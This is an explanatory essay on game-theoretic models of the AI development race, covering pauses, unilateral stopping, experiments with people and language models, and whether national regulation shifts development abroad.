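The figures for level states compare how much racing raises the chance of winning safely with how much it raises the risk of losing control. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, but it also raises the risk of losing control from zero to 12.3%. Pausing is therefore better if losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival is already racing, joining in raises the state's chance of a safe win from 18% to 42.5%, while the total risk of losing control rises only from 12.3% to 15%. Staying out is then better only if losing control is more than about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

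Level rivals can therefore be in three of the paper's four "strategic worlds". When C is below 1.6, both race, which the paper calls Preemption. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, which is a stag hunt. When C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

A lead of 0.2 changes the outcome. The leader would always rather pause if the follower did, but when C is below 1.35 the follower races regardless, and the leader's best reply is to race as well. When C is between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is the fourth world, Subversion. Pausing serves the leader's own interest, because it still wins 62% of the time at the slower pace and its caution cuts the total risk of losing control from 15% to 5.7%. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% if it races while the leader is careful,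 and it considers that worth the extra danger.

Once C is above 3.6, the follower pauses too. Below 16.4, it would still race if the leader did, but the leader pauses for its own reasons. The two states therefore reach a joint pause without having to trust each other. With these values of W and σ, the world of Trust disappears once Δ is greater than about 0.13.

In the LessWrong example, winning was worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. On the same scale as before, with losing at 0 and winning at 1, doom is −4, so C is 4. Two evenly matched states with these values would be in a stag hunt. With a gap of 0.2, both would pause.

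### Slowing down is not the same as stopping

These results depend on what the model means by a pause. A state that pauses still wins 18% of the time against a racing rival of equal strength, and 62% of the time if it is ahead. A state that had really stopped would never win, so the model's pause is better described as developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety.

If pausing instead means halting permanently, a state that halts alone makes its rival certain to win, with a 15% risk of losing control. If the state races too, whoever wins will have raced, so the risk is still 15%. C therefore cancels, as it does in the RAND model, and racing is better by the state's chance of winning × s × W. For level states with W = 1, that is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, whatever the value of C. For the leader with a gap of 0.2, it is 0.75, so the state with the most reason to slow down alone would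 also lose most by halting alone. A halt of a few months lies between these cases, since a state that later resumes may still win.

The thresholds are also sensitive to σ, which nobody knows how to measure. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing gives less of an advantage, and level states should stop alone when C is above about 2.2. If σ is 0.05, they should stop alone only when C is above about 53. The winner's advantage, W, matters less. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 8.9 to 5.9.

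In the model, a single number, s, sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. Counterintuitively, the threshold for stopping alone rises from 8.9 to about 21 if racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, because the formula assumes that the more reckless state is also much faster. In reality, a developer could take a large extra risk and save only a few weeks, in which case stopping alone would be much easier to justify than these figures suggest.

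The paper acknowledges that it also simplifies by assuming the race ends as soon as one state has superintelligence. If the loser carried on and built its own, that could add a further danger, which would strengthen the case for staying out. The paper shows that lone restraint can serve a state's interests, but not that any state now believes it would. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the same researchers, takes current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they would lose.

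### Why developers race at an expected loss

A developer may believe the race will leave it worse off than if nobody built the technology, and still have good reason to take part. In the LessWrong example with a 20% risk of doom, finishing first is worth −1 and finishing second −2.6. Both are worse than the 0 from a joint pause, but a developer that expects a race still tries to finish first.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

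Wioletta Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the RAND result with companies in place of countries. It may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they spend billions on development. No company can improve matters by quitting the race on its own, but a rule that binds everybody would free them all from it.

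Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the name "suicide region" to the conditions under which players race at an expected loss. Tan looks at the moment when AGI is ready to deploy. Suppose that it is worth V if it stays under control, that deploying it costs I, that it escapes control with probability q, and that the resulting disaster costs each side D. The player that deploys first gets most of the value, and the other gets a share f. Their average payoffs are:

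- deploying first: (1 − f)(1 − q)V − qD − I
- coming second: f(1 − q)V − qD

The term qD appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player prefers to be first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2f)(1 − q)), but deployment has a positive payoff only if V is above (I + qD)/((1 − f)(1 − q)). The suicide region lies between these two thresholds.

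Let I be 1, q 20%, D 20 and f 0, so that the winner takes everything. Players want to be first if V is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 6.25. If V is 4, the player that deploys can expect −1.8, but it still deploys because coming second would bring −4. Doubling D to 40 leaves the lower threshold at 1.25 and raises the upper one to 11.25. A worse disaster thus enlarges the suicide region without making any player more careful. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking can expect to avoid the disaster, so a larger D discourages it from striking.

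Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. A developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has another reason to be first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium is D times the difference between the two risks. If a developer puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 40%, and D is 20, the premium is 4, and by its own estimates it should deploy even if the AI has no economic value. Tan infers that a limited accident, of the kind people hope would serve as a warning, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up. Each developer could take the accident as proof that the others must not get there first.

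Tan reaches a different conclusion about danger from Abraham and colleagues because their models start at different points. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, a country can still hope that its rival will hold back, and a greater danger makes it more willing to hold back too. Tan assumes that the race is under way and compares being first with being second at the same date and level of risk, which amounts to assuming that someone will deploy now. But Tan's model also assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, so a player that waits may face a smaller risk later if its rival does not deploy in the meantime.

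Suppose that waiting would reduce q from 20% to 5%. With V = 4, I = 1 and D = 20, deploying after the wait is worth 1.8, compared with −1.8 for deploying now and −4 if the rival goes first. The player should wait if it thinks its chance of being overtaken is below about 62%. If D is 40, that threshold rises to 75%, so a greater danger does favor waiting when waiting can reduce the risk. Tan accepts that a leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy.

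## Can stopping first lead the rival to stop as well?

A developer that visibly stops may change what its rival does next. Models in which each developer chooses only once leave out this effect. If the rival would respond by stopping too, stopping first leads to a joint pause, so the developer should compare the payoff from racing with the payoff from mutual restraint.

### Punishment has to come before AGI does

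Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they expect to play it repeatedly. Each can hold back for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after a single betrayal, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both will betray. Because both will betray in the last round whatever happens earlier, the threat can't deter betrayal in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round.

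Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. In the repeated version of their model, each round has a probability p of passing without AGI. A country that breaks a mutual slowdown improves its odds of coming first for one round only, because its rival then accelerates too and the odds are even again. But if AGI arrives in that very round, the rival never gets to respond. The country bears the harm from haste, c, in either case. Leaving aside anything the countries earn along the way, the threat keeps both of them cautious if

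c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, as before, the right-hand side is 1.6 × (1 − p). A harm of 1, which made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma, sustains caution in the repeated game if the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5%. If that chance is 80%, defecting gains 1.28, which exceeds the harm, so the slowdown collapses. If it is 10%, defecting gains only 0.16 and the slowdown holds.

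A round effectively lasts as long as the rival takes to notice and respond, so the danger is that AGI arrives before the rival can do so. Abraham and colleagues treat the chance of this as the same in every round but accept that it could rise as knowledge accumulates. The threat of a response would then weaken as AGI came closer.

Earnings from weaker AI matter too. Let C be what each country earns per round when both hold back, D what each earns when both race, and F what a country earns by racing alone. The full condition is

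c + p/(1 − p) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

When AGI is far off, the difference between C and D determines whether caution lasts. At p = 0.9, that difference is multiplied by nine. With c = 1, C = 2, D = 1 and F = 3, the left-hand side is 10 and the right-hand side is 1.96, so caution lasts. If C and D are swapped, the left-hand side falls to −8 and both countries race. The AI industry may be closer to the second case, since better models can bring in money sooner, although racing also costs more.

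A grim trigger keeps a slowdown going once it has begun. It gives two rivals who are already racing no way to start one.

### How a stop can bring about another

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with two firms already racing. Both advance at the same constant speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Each month that the frontier keeps moving, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

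A firm whose rival has already stopped keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profit from another month exceeds that month's risk of losing all its future profits. If the gain is 6% and the risk is 4%, the month multiplies the value of those profits by 1.06 × 0.96, or about 1.018, so the firm continues. If the gain is 4% and the risk is 6%, the factor is 1.04 × 0.94, or about 0.978, so it stops. The firm's discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the firm keeps earning while it develops.

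As the technology advances, it eventually reaches a threshold beyond which the hazard exceeds the gain. Suppose both firms reach this threshold and each can immediately see what the other does. If one stops, the other's gain from continuing alone is smaller than the hazard, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore bring about a joint stop by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under these conditions the frontier does not pass the threshold in any equilibrium.

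Before the threshold, one firm's stopping does not lead its rival to stop. If a firm stops while the gain is 6% and the hazard is 4%, the rival continues until its own gain falls below the hazard. Part of that gain comes at the first firm's expense. If a month of progress by one firm takes 4% off the other's profit, two firms advancing together each gain only about 2% a month, which is less than the 4% hazard. Both would do better if both stopped now, but neither can bring that about by stopping alone.

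Rivalry can make firms stop much later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rises steadily as two firms develop. If a technical lead brought no extra market share, they would stop after about 1.0 units of time, when the hazard was 0.3 per unit. When a lead does bring market share, they stop after about 3.5 units, when the hazard is 0.8. A higher hazard at every stage would make them stop sooner. Tan found that a worse disaster made no player more careful, but Tan's players could not end the danger by stopping.

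### What if the rival is slow to notice?

If a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice, the rival's technology keeps improving while its own stands still, and the danger continues. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, even though disaster is then certain. Learning sooner rules this out, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep racing past the threshold. As the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

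Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a case in which the hazard already exceeds the gain. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, λ the hazard and r the discount rate. An endless race is an equilibrium only if the average delay before a firm notices a stop is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

Their example uses α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. With time measured in years, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and the critical delay is 0.75/0.05 = 15 years. Firms that are certain of each other's willingness to stop can therefore tolerate long delays in news. A successful stop is worth ten years of current profit, while an endless race is worth little more than one year's worth.

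### What if the rival would never stop?

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the rival is certainly willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. They call such a firm "crazy", but a company or government that saw no danger would behave the same way. In this model, trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. Public statements may raise it a little. At Davos in January 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor paused too.

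Suppose the average delay is two years and the other numbers stay the same. Measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.176. Stopping first is worth 3.243 if the rival follows once it notices, and 0.741 if it never does. Stopping first is therefore better than racing forever only if trust is above (1.176 − 0.741)/(3.243 − 0.741), or about 17%.

Two firms need less trust to stop on the same date than one needs to stop first. If the rival is willing to stop, a firm's payoff is 10 if both stop on that date and 5.45 if it races until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Waiting for proof lowers the firm's payoff by 4.55 against a willing rival and raises it by about 0.44 against one that never stops. Stopping on the date is therefore better if the firm thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing.

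These two thresholds create three zones:

- **Low trust (below 9%):** every equilibrium is a race to ruin, even if both firms are in fact willing to stop.
- **Medium trust (9% to 17%):** both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is both racing for ever. Neither firm will go first.
- **High trust (above 17%):** stopping first beats an endless race. Two willing firms may still hold out against each other, but the chance that they never stop falls quickly as trust grows. At 50% trust it is at most about 4%.

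The percentages are low because disaster is close in this example. If the hazard were 0.55 a year instead of 1, a firm would need about 44% trust in its rival to stop first.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. It also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, which tempts firms to keep going past a shared stopping date. The table shows both effects for a firm that thinks there is a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop. The payoffs are again in years of current profit.

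| Average delay | Stop on a shared date | Race on until there is proof | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If proof takes three years to arrive, willing firms can stop together, because waiting for it would take too long. If it takes one year, each firm prefers to wait, so nobody stops and the race ends in ruin. At six months, stopping first is better than never stopping. Even then the guarantee is weak, because the chance that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 89%.

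This argument against half-measures in monitoring is narrow. With these numbers, faster news can destroy a joint stop without replacing it only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the shared date breaks down.

A more serious worry is the assumption that danger ends when development does, since an AI system that already exists may remain dangerous. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh's rule changes, and a firm stops only when its proportional gain is below the monthly increase in the hazard divided by r + λ. If the hazard is rising by 0.1 percentage points a month and r is 1%, the firm that stopped at a gain of 4% and a hazard of 6% would now carry on, because the new threshold is 0.1/(1 + 6), or about 1.4%. A severe hazard that stays level would never stop the race, because stopping would not reduce it.

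### Slowing down with the option to resume

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months later, lets firms slow down for a while and then speed up again, as real developers can. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 (no progress) and 1 (a firm's full speed). Danger again arises when a firm develops past the level that safety research can handle, and pausing does not end the danger until safety research catches up. Two firms that start at the safe level can therefore avoid all danger by pacing, which here means developing at speed g.

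Pacing costs them growth. When both firms advance together at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β. At speed g, they grow at g(α − β). Both firms prefer pacing for ever to racing for ever if the effective hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the safe level the same value as it has under the real, changing hazard. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5%. If the hazard is 3%, racing brings 10% growth less a 3% risk of losing everything, or 7%, which beats safe growth of 5%. Pacing is better if the hazard is 7%, because racing then leaves 3%.

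This condition compares two joint outcomes, but whether the firms reach the better one depends on what each gains by changing course alone. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more than it would if both slowed down, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit at the full rate. Its growth falls by (1 − g)α instead of (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5, α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, its growth falls by 10%, compared with 5% if both slow down.

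The paper finds three regions when firms base their choices only on their current positions:

| Effective hazard, with g = 0.5, α = 0.20, β = 0.10 | Lasting pacing from a level start | Both always racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| 5% to 10% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 10% | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff equals the one in the preference condition, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing. The upper cutoff has no counterpart in that condition. Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs, to 2% and 4% if g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the hazard is constant above the safe level.

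When one firm is ahead, joint pacing can begin with the leader slowing down while the follower races to catch up, after which both pace. If the leader slows to half speed (g = 0.5), a follower six months behind would need a year to draw level. The follower's progress adds no danger while it is still behind, and it may have good reason to slow down once it catches up. Until then, restraint can look like a failure, because one company is holding back while its rival races, as critics predict.

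A leader that stops first cannot be sure its rival will stop too. In one of the paper's examples, with a hazard in the middle region, the follower keeps racing after it catches up, and the leader has to resume. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. The failed attempt costs it only about 1.5%, but a firm sure of this outcome would not slow down. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting would cost too much.

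The paper also examines what a firm can secure by pausing alone, without any promise from its rival. If one firm pauses, the other is left in front and must decide how far to outrun safety research. A disaster would end that firm's profits too, so its self-interest gives the paused firm some protection. This raises the minimum payoff that the paused firm can count on, and repeating the argument at earlier points in the race raises it further. The result does not mean that the rival will stop, but it does limit the chance of disaster by any given date, because both firms can receive at least this minimum only if disaster is not too likely. It holds in every equilibrium that starts with the firms tied at the safe level, provided that firms discount the future heavily (r > α) and safety research advances at more than half the firms' full speed.

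### Models that the rival cannot see

In a variant of the model, firms develop AI internally before they release it, so a firm's progress becomes visible and affects profits and danger only after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. If the lag is six months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of work at full speed.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. In between, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard is a constant λ above the safe level, racing in secret is worth

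(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Suppose all the rates are yearly, r is 12% and λ is 6%. Pacing is then worth 14.3 years of initial profit. Racing in secret is worth 13.1 with a one-year lag and 15.4 with a five-year lag, and the two are equal at about three years. With a hazard of 5.2%, just above the lower cutoff, the longest tolerable lag is only about seven months.

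Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the arguments for and against pacing are nearly balanced. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the AI-testing research organisation METR, follow their internal work. Such transparency always makes pacing easier in the paper's model, but in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could do harm because of doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. The later model removes that doubt by assuming that both firms are rational and know it.

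### How people play the race

People do not always follow equilibrium strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, earning 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

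The winner of the race could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would get about 5.

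The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players took as many risks at a maximum of 90% as at 60%, and how much risk they took in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common in a third condition, added later, with a maximum of 10%.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Among 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. This fits the idea that restraint can lead to restraint in return, but does not prove it, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the race and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

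The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both sides had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 60%, the most successful strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who do this will choose Unsafe forever, although either would switch to Safe if the other switched first. When the maximum risk was 90%, opening with Safe and then copying the rival did best.

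In the experiment, unlike in the catastrophe models, a setback from Unsafe development hit only the player who had taken the risk. Players could also see each other's last move, which removed the problem of hidden progress.

### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven models, the rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

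Players with similar averages could still behave differently. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Almost all the sequences from the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both of which opened with each side playing Safe. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it had little to do with GPT-5-nano's choices. A rival's restraint might therefore influence one model but not another.

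The models may not have understood the game well. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Instructing a model to adopt the most daring personality instead of the most cautious raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are better evidence of how models respond to a prompt than of how a company or state would respond to a rival's pause.

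### More than two firms

The frontier of AI has more than two developers, but their number need not matter if each can see what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh note that their threshold result extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and that each of them can count on the rest in the same way, down to the last firm, which stops because that is in its own interest.

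The more rivals a firm has, the less confident it can be that all of them will follow its stop. Suppose it thinks that each of four rivals is 80% likely to follow, independently of the others. The chance that all four will follow is only 0.8⁴, or 41%, and a single firm that carries on can keep advancing the frontier. Gan finds that companies also demand a larger reduction in hazard in return for delaying when there are more of them. If the other inputs stay the same, the reduction a company would demand for a month's delay is about 4.3% with two companies, 8.3% with three and 16.3% with five.

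Experiments offer little guidance so far. Pham and colleagues tested two language models in races with three, four and five players, and neither model took steadily more risks as the group grew. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so the effect of group size alone remains unknown.

In single-choice models, stopping alone can leave a firm better off if a second racer adds to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this added risk could also make others less likely to follow, because a firm that drops out would make the race safer for those still in it, and they might then race for longer.

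## Does regulation in one country only move development elsewhere?

A national rule lets a country's developers slow down together, but those in other countries can still carry on. The claim that this makes national rules futile contains four predictions:

- Domestic developers will move abroad.
- Foreign rivals will fill the gap.
- The danger will cross the border anyway.
- The regulating country will bear the cost and get nothing for it.

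Some of these claims can be true without the others. A rival may catch up even if no company moves abroad, and a country may become safer by restraining its own developers even if foreign ones still endanger it.

OpenAI has used the first two predictions. In 2023, Sam Altman said that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this among examples of companies and governments using competition as an argument against oversight. Leaving would have taken ChatGPT away from Europeans, but it would not have moved any training runs, because OpenAI trained its models in the United States. In a 2025 submission to the White House, the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It listed regulatory arbitrage among China's advantages, meaning that Chinese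 developers would gain from laws that individual states imposed on American developers.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also holds that national restraint would mostly benefit rivals. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would hurt America's chances of reaching superintelligence first. Leavy also thinks it would discourage American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, when China already leads in these.

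Dario Amodei opposes a US pause without China, but he does not reject national regulation, and he thinks China's pace could change. In his statement of 6 December 2026, he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try", according to The Express Tribune. He thought a global slowdown was more realistic if democracies adopted controls, including security and export measures that constrain China, while China limited its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists national regulation among the measures he had in mind.

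### Leakage in climate policy

Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether one country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions before others agreed to. In a 1991 paper on unilateral action, Michael Hoel modelled countries that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from total world emissions. When one country cuts, the total falls, and each additional tonne does slightly less harm. The other countries then have less reason to hold back, so they emit somewhat more.

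In a simple two-country version, each country's benefit from an extra tonne of emissions falls as it emits more, and the damage from an extra tonne rises with total emissions. Let k be the rate at which that damage rises divided by the rate at which the benefit falls. The second country then replaces a share k/(1 + k) of whatever the first one cuts, which economists call the leakage rate. If k is 0.25, the leakage rate is 20%, so a cut of 100 tonnes at home causes 20 more abroad and the total falls by 80. The leakage rate in this model is always below 100%, so a cut always reduces total emissions.

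But Hoel also found that cutting emissions before negotiations begin may weaken a country's bargaining position, and that the resulting agreement can leave total emissions higher than if the country had waited.

Leakage can also occur when factories move, or when lower demand for coal and oil in one country makes them cheaper for everyone else. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of modelling studies found typical leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%, when the regulating countries put no charge on imports. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's charge for emissions caused leakage from European manufacturing, although many factories had received free permits. Abiri cites another review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

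Each of these channels has a counterpart in AI. If American companies bought fewer chips, foreign ones could buy them more cheaply. Researchers could also leave. Abiri reports that in 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China. But the estimates from heavy industry are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because a company can rent a foreign data centre much faster than it can move a steelworks. A government can prevent this by applying its rule to the company wherever it trains its models, but researchers and customers could still go elsewhere.

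### When the danger follows the frontier

A unilateral pause can lose its effect even if no development moves abroad. Much of the danger from AI depends on the frontier, because a new capability arrives when the first developer reaches it, however many others are behind. If the leader pauses, a follower can still get there by continuing as it would have done anyway. Carbon dioxide is different because each tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, so one country's cut reduces the total damage if emissions don't rise elsewhere.

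Let L be the leader's head start in months and T the length of its pause. Let v be the follower's speed during the pause, where 1 is its normal speed and also the leader's. The follower catches up after L/v months. A pause no longer than that delays the frontier by all of T. A longer pause delays it by

L + (1 − v)T

| Delay to the frontier when L = 6 | Follower at half speed | Follower at normal speed | Follower a quarter faster |
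|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month pause | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6-month pause | 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 12-month pause | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 24-month pause | 18 months | 6 months | none |

If the follower keeps its speed, a three-month pause by the leader delays the frontier by three months, but a twelve-month pause delays it by only six, because the follower catches up after six months and then advances the frontier itself. If the follower's speed halves because it relied on the leader's published work, open models or outputs, it needs the full twelve months to catch up, and the pause delays the frontier by twelve months.

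Leakage occurs only in the right-hand column, where the pause makes the follower go faster. With that much leakage, a pause of more than two years would bring advanced AI sooner than no pause.

How much of its lead the leader loses also depends on v, the follower's speed during the pause. After a pause of length T, the remaining lead is L − vT. If the leader starts six months ahead and the follower keeps its normal speed, a three-month pause halves the lead, and a twelve-month pause leaves the former leader six months behind. If the follower's speed halves, the two are level after twelve months.

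A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. If it continues at half speed while the follower keeps its normal pace, the follower takes a year to close a six-month gap. The frontier is then six months behind where it would otherwise have been, the same delay as if the leader had paused until the follower caught up.

Some harms, such as fraud and propaganda, depend on how many people use AI for them rather than on how advanced the best models are, because existing models are already good enough. A rule against these uses can protect people at home however advanced models become abroad.

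### How far ahead is the United States?

On an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps between 4 and 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible gap of up to nine months.

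The gap looks much smaller when measured by test scores. In the same month as CAISI's test, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's estimate that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

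These figures can all be right, because when the best models get nearly everything right on a test, a gap of a few percentage points can represent many months of work. The gap in months matters for a pause because it determines when a follower catches up. If Chinese developers kept their normal speed, an American halt could delay the frontier by about 7 months based on Epoch AI's average gap, or by 4 or 14 months based on its shortest and longest gaps. However, both Epoch AI and CAISI compare released models, and companies in either country may have better unreleased ones.

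One strong model can narrow the gap quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on an independent index. On tests Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of 35 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 12.

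### How much would the follower slow down?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China currently moves as fast as the United States, these figures imply that a US halt would slow China to between a third and two-thirds of its normal pace. The example above uses the middle of that range, half speed.

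The project's reason is that Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in America and rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company that distils needs a better model to learn from, so it gains less as it catches up with a frontier that has stopped advancing. In May 2026, Anthropic also said that Chinese labs had stayed close to the frontier through large-scale distillation and gaps in the export controls on chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the kind of model that others distil.

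Access to chips affects what a follower can do on its own. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. In early 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model with a training run that cost about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though its total development costs were probably far higher. A company that finds such savings itself would slow down less during an American halt than one that mostly copies. Nobody has observed a long American halt, so the estimate of a year remains a forecast.

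Open weights let anyone become a follower. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Leavy reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, three billion times in six months. If frontier developers halted and open-weight developers could keep their speed, a model of the same ability would be free to download in about four months.

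Capabilities also spread because training gets cheaper. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or by half roughly every six months. A pause by the leader cannot stop this decline for existing capabilities, but it can delay when the next level of capability starts to get cheaper.

A cautious country that fell behind could also use open models, distillation and cheaper training to catch up, unless the new leader had already gained a decisive advantage.

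### Spillovers of harm and benefit

Critics are right that a rule at home cannot keep out every danger from abroad. Neither a virus designed with a foreign model nor an AI system that had escaped its developers' control would stop at the border. But the rule can still reduce the total risk. If, for example, American projects create 6 percentage points of risk in a year and Chinese projects another 4, a rule that halves the American part reduces the total from 10 points to 7.

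As with two racers, this addition is valid only if the projects create separate risks. Otherwise the rule only gains time, and its value depends on how people use that time.

Safety research done in one country can also help people in others. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would require American companies to spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all of it. The proposal was designed this way because regulators would struggle to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company could hardly use the published research to get ahead, because its competitors would read about any advance too.

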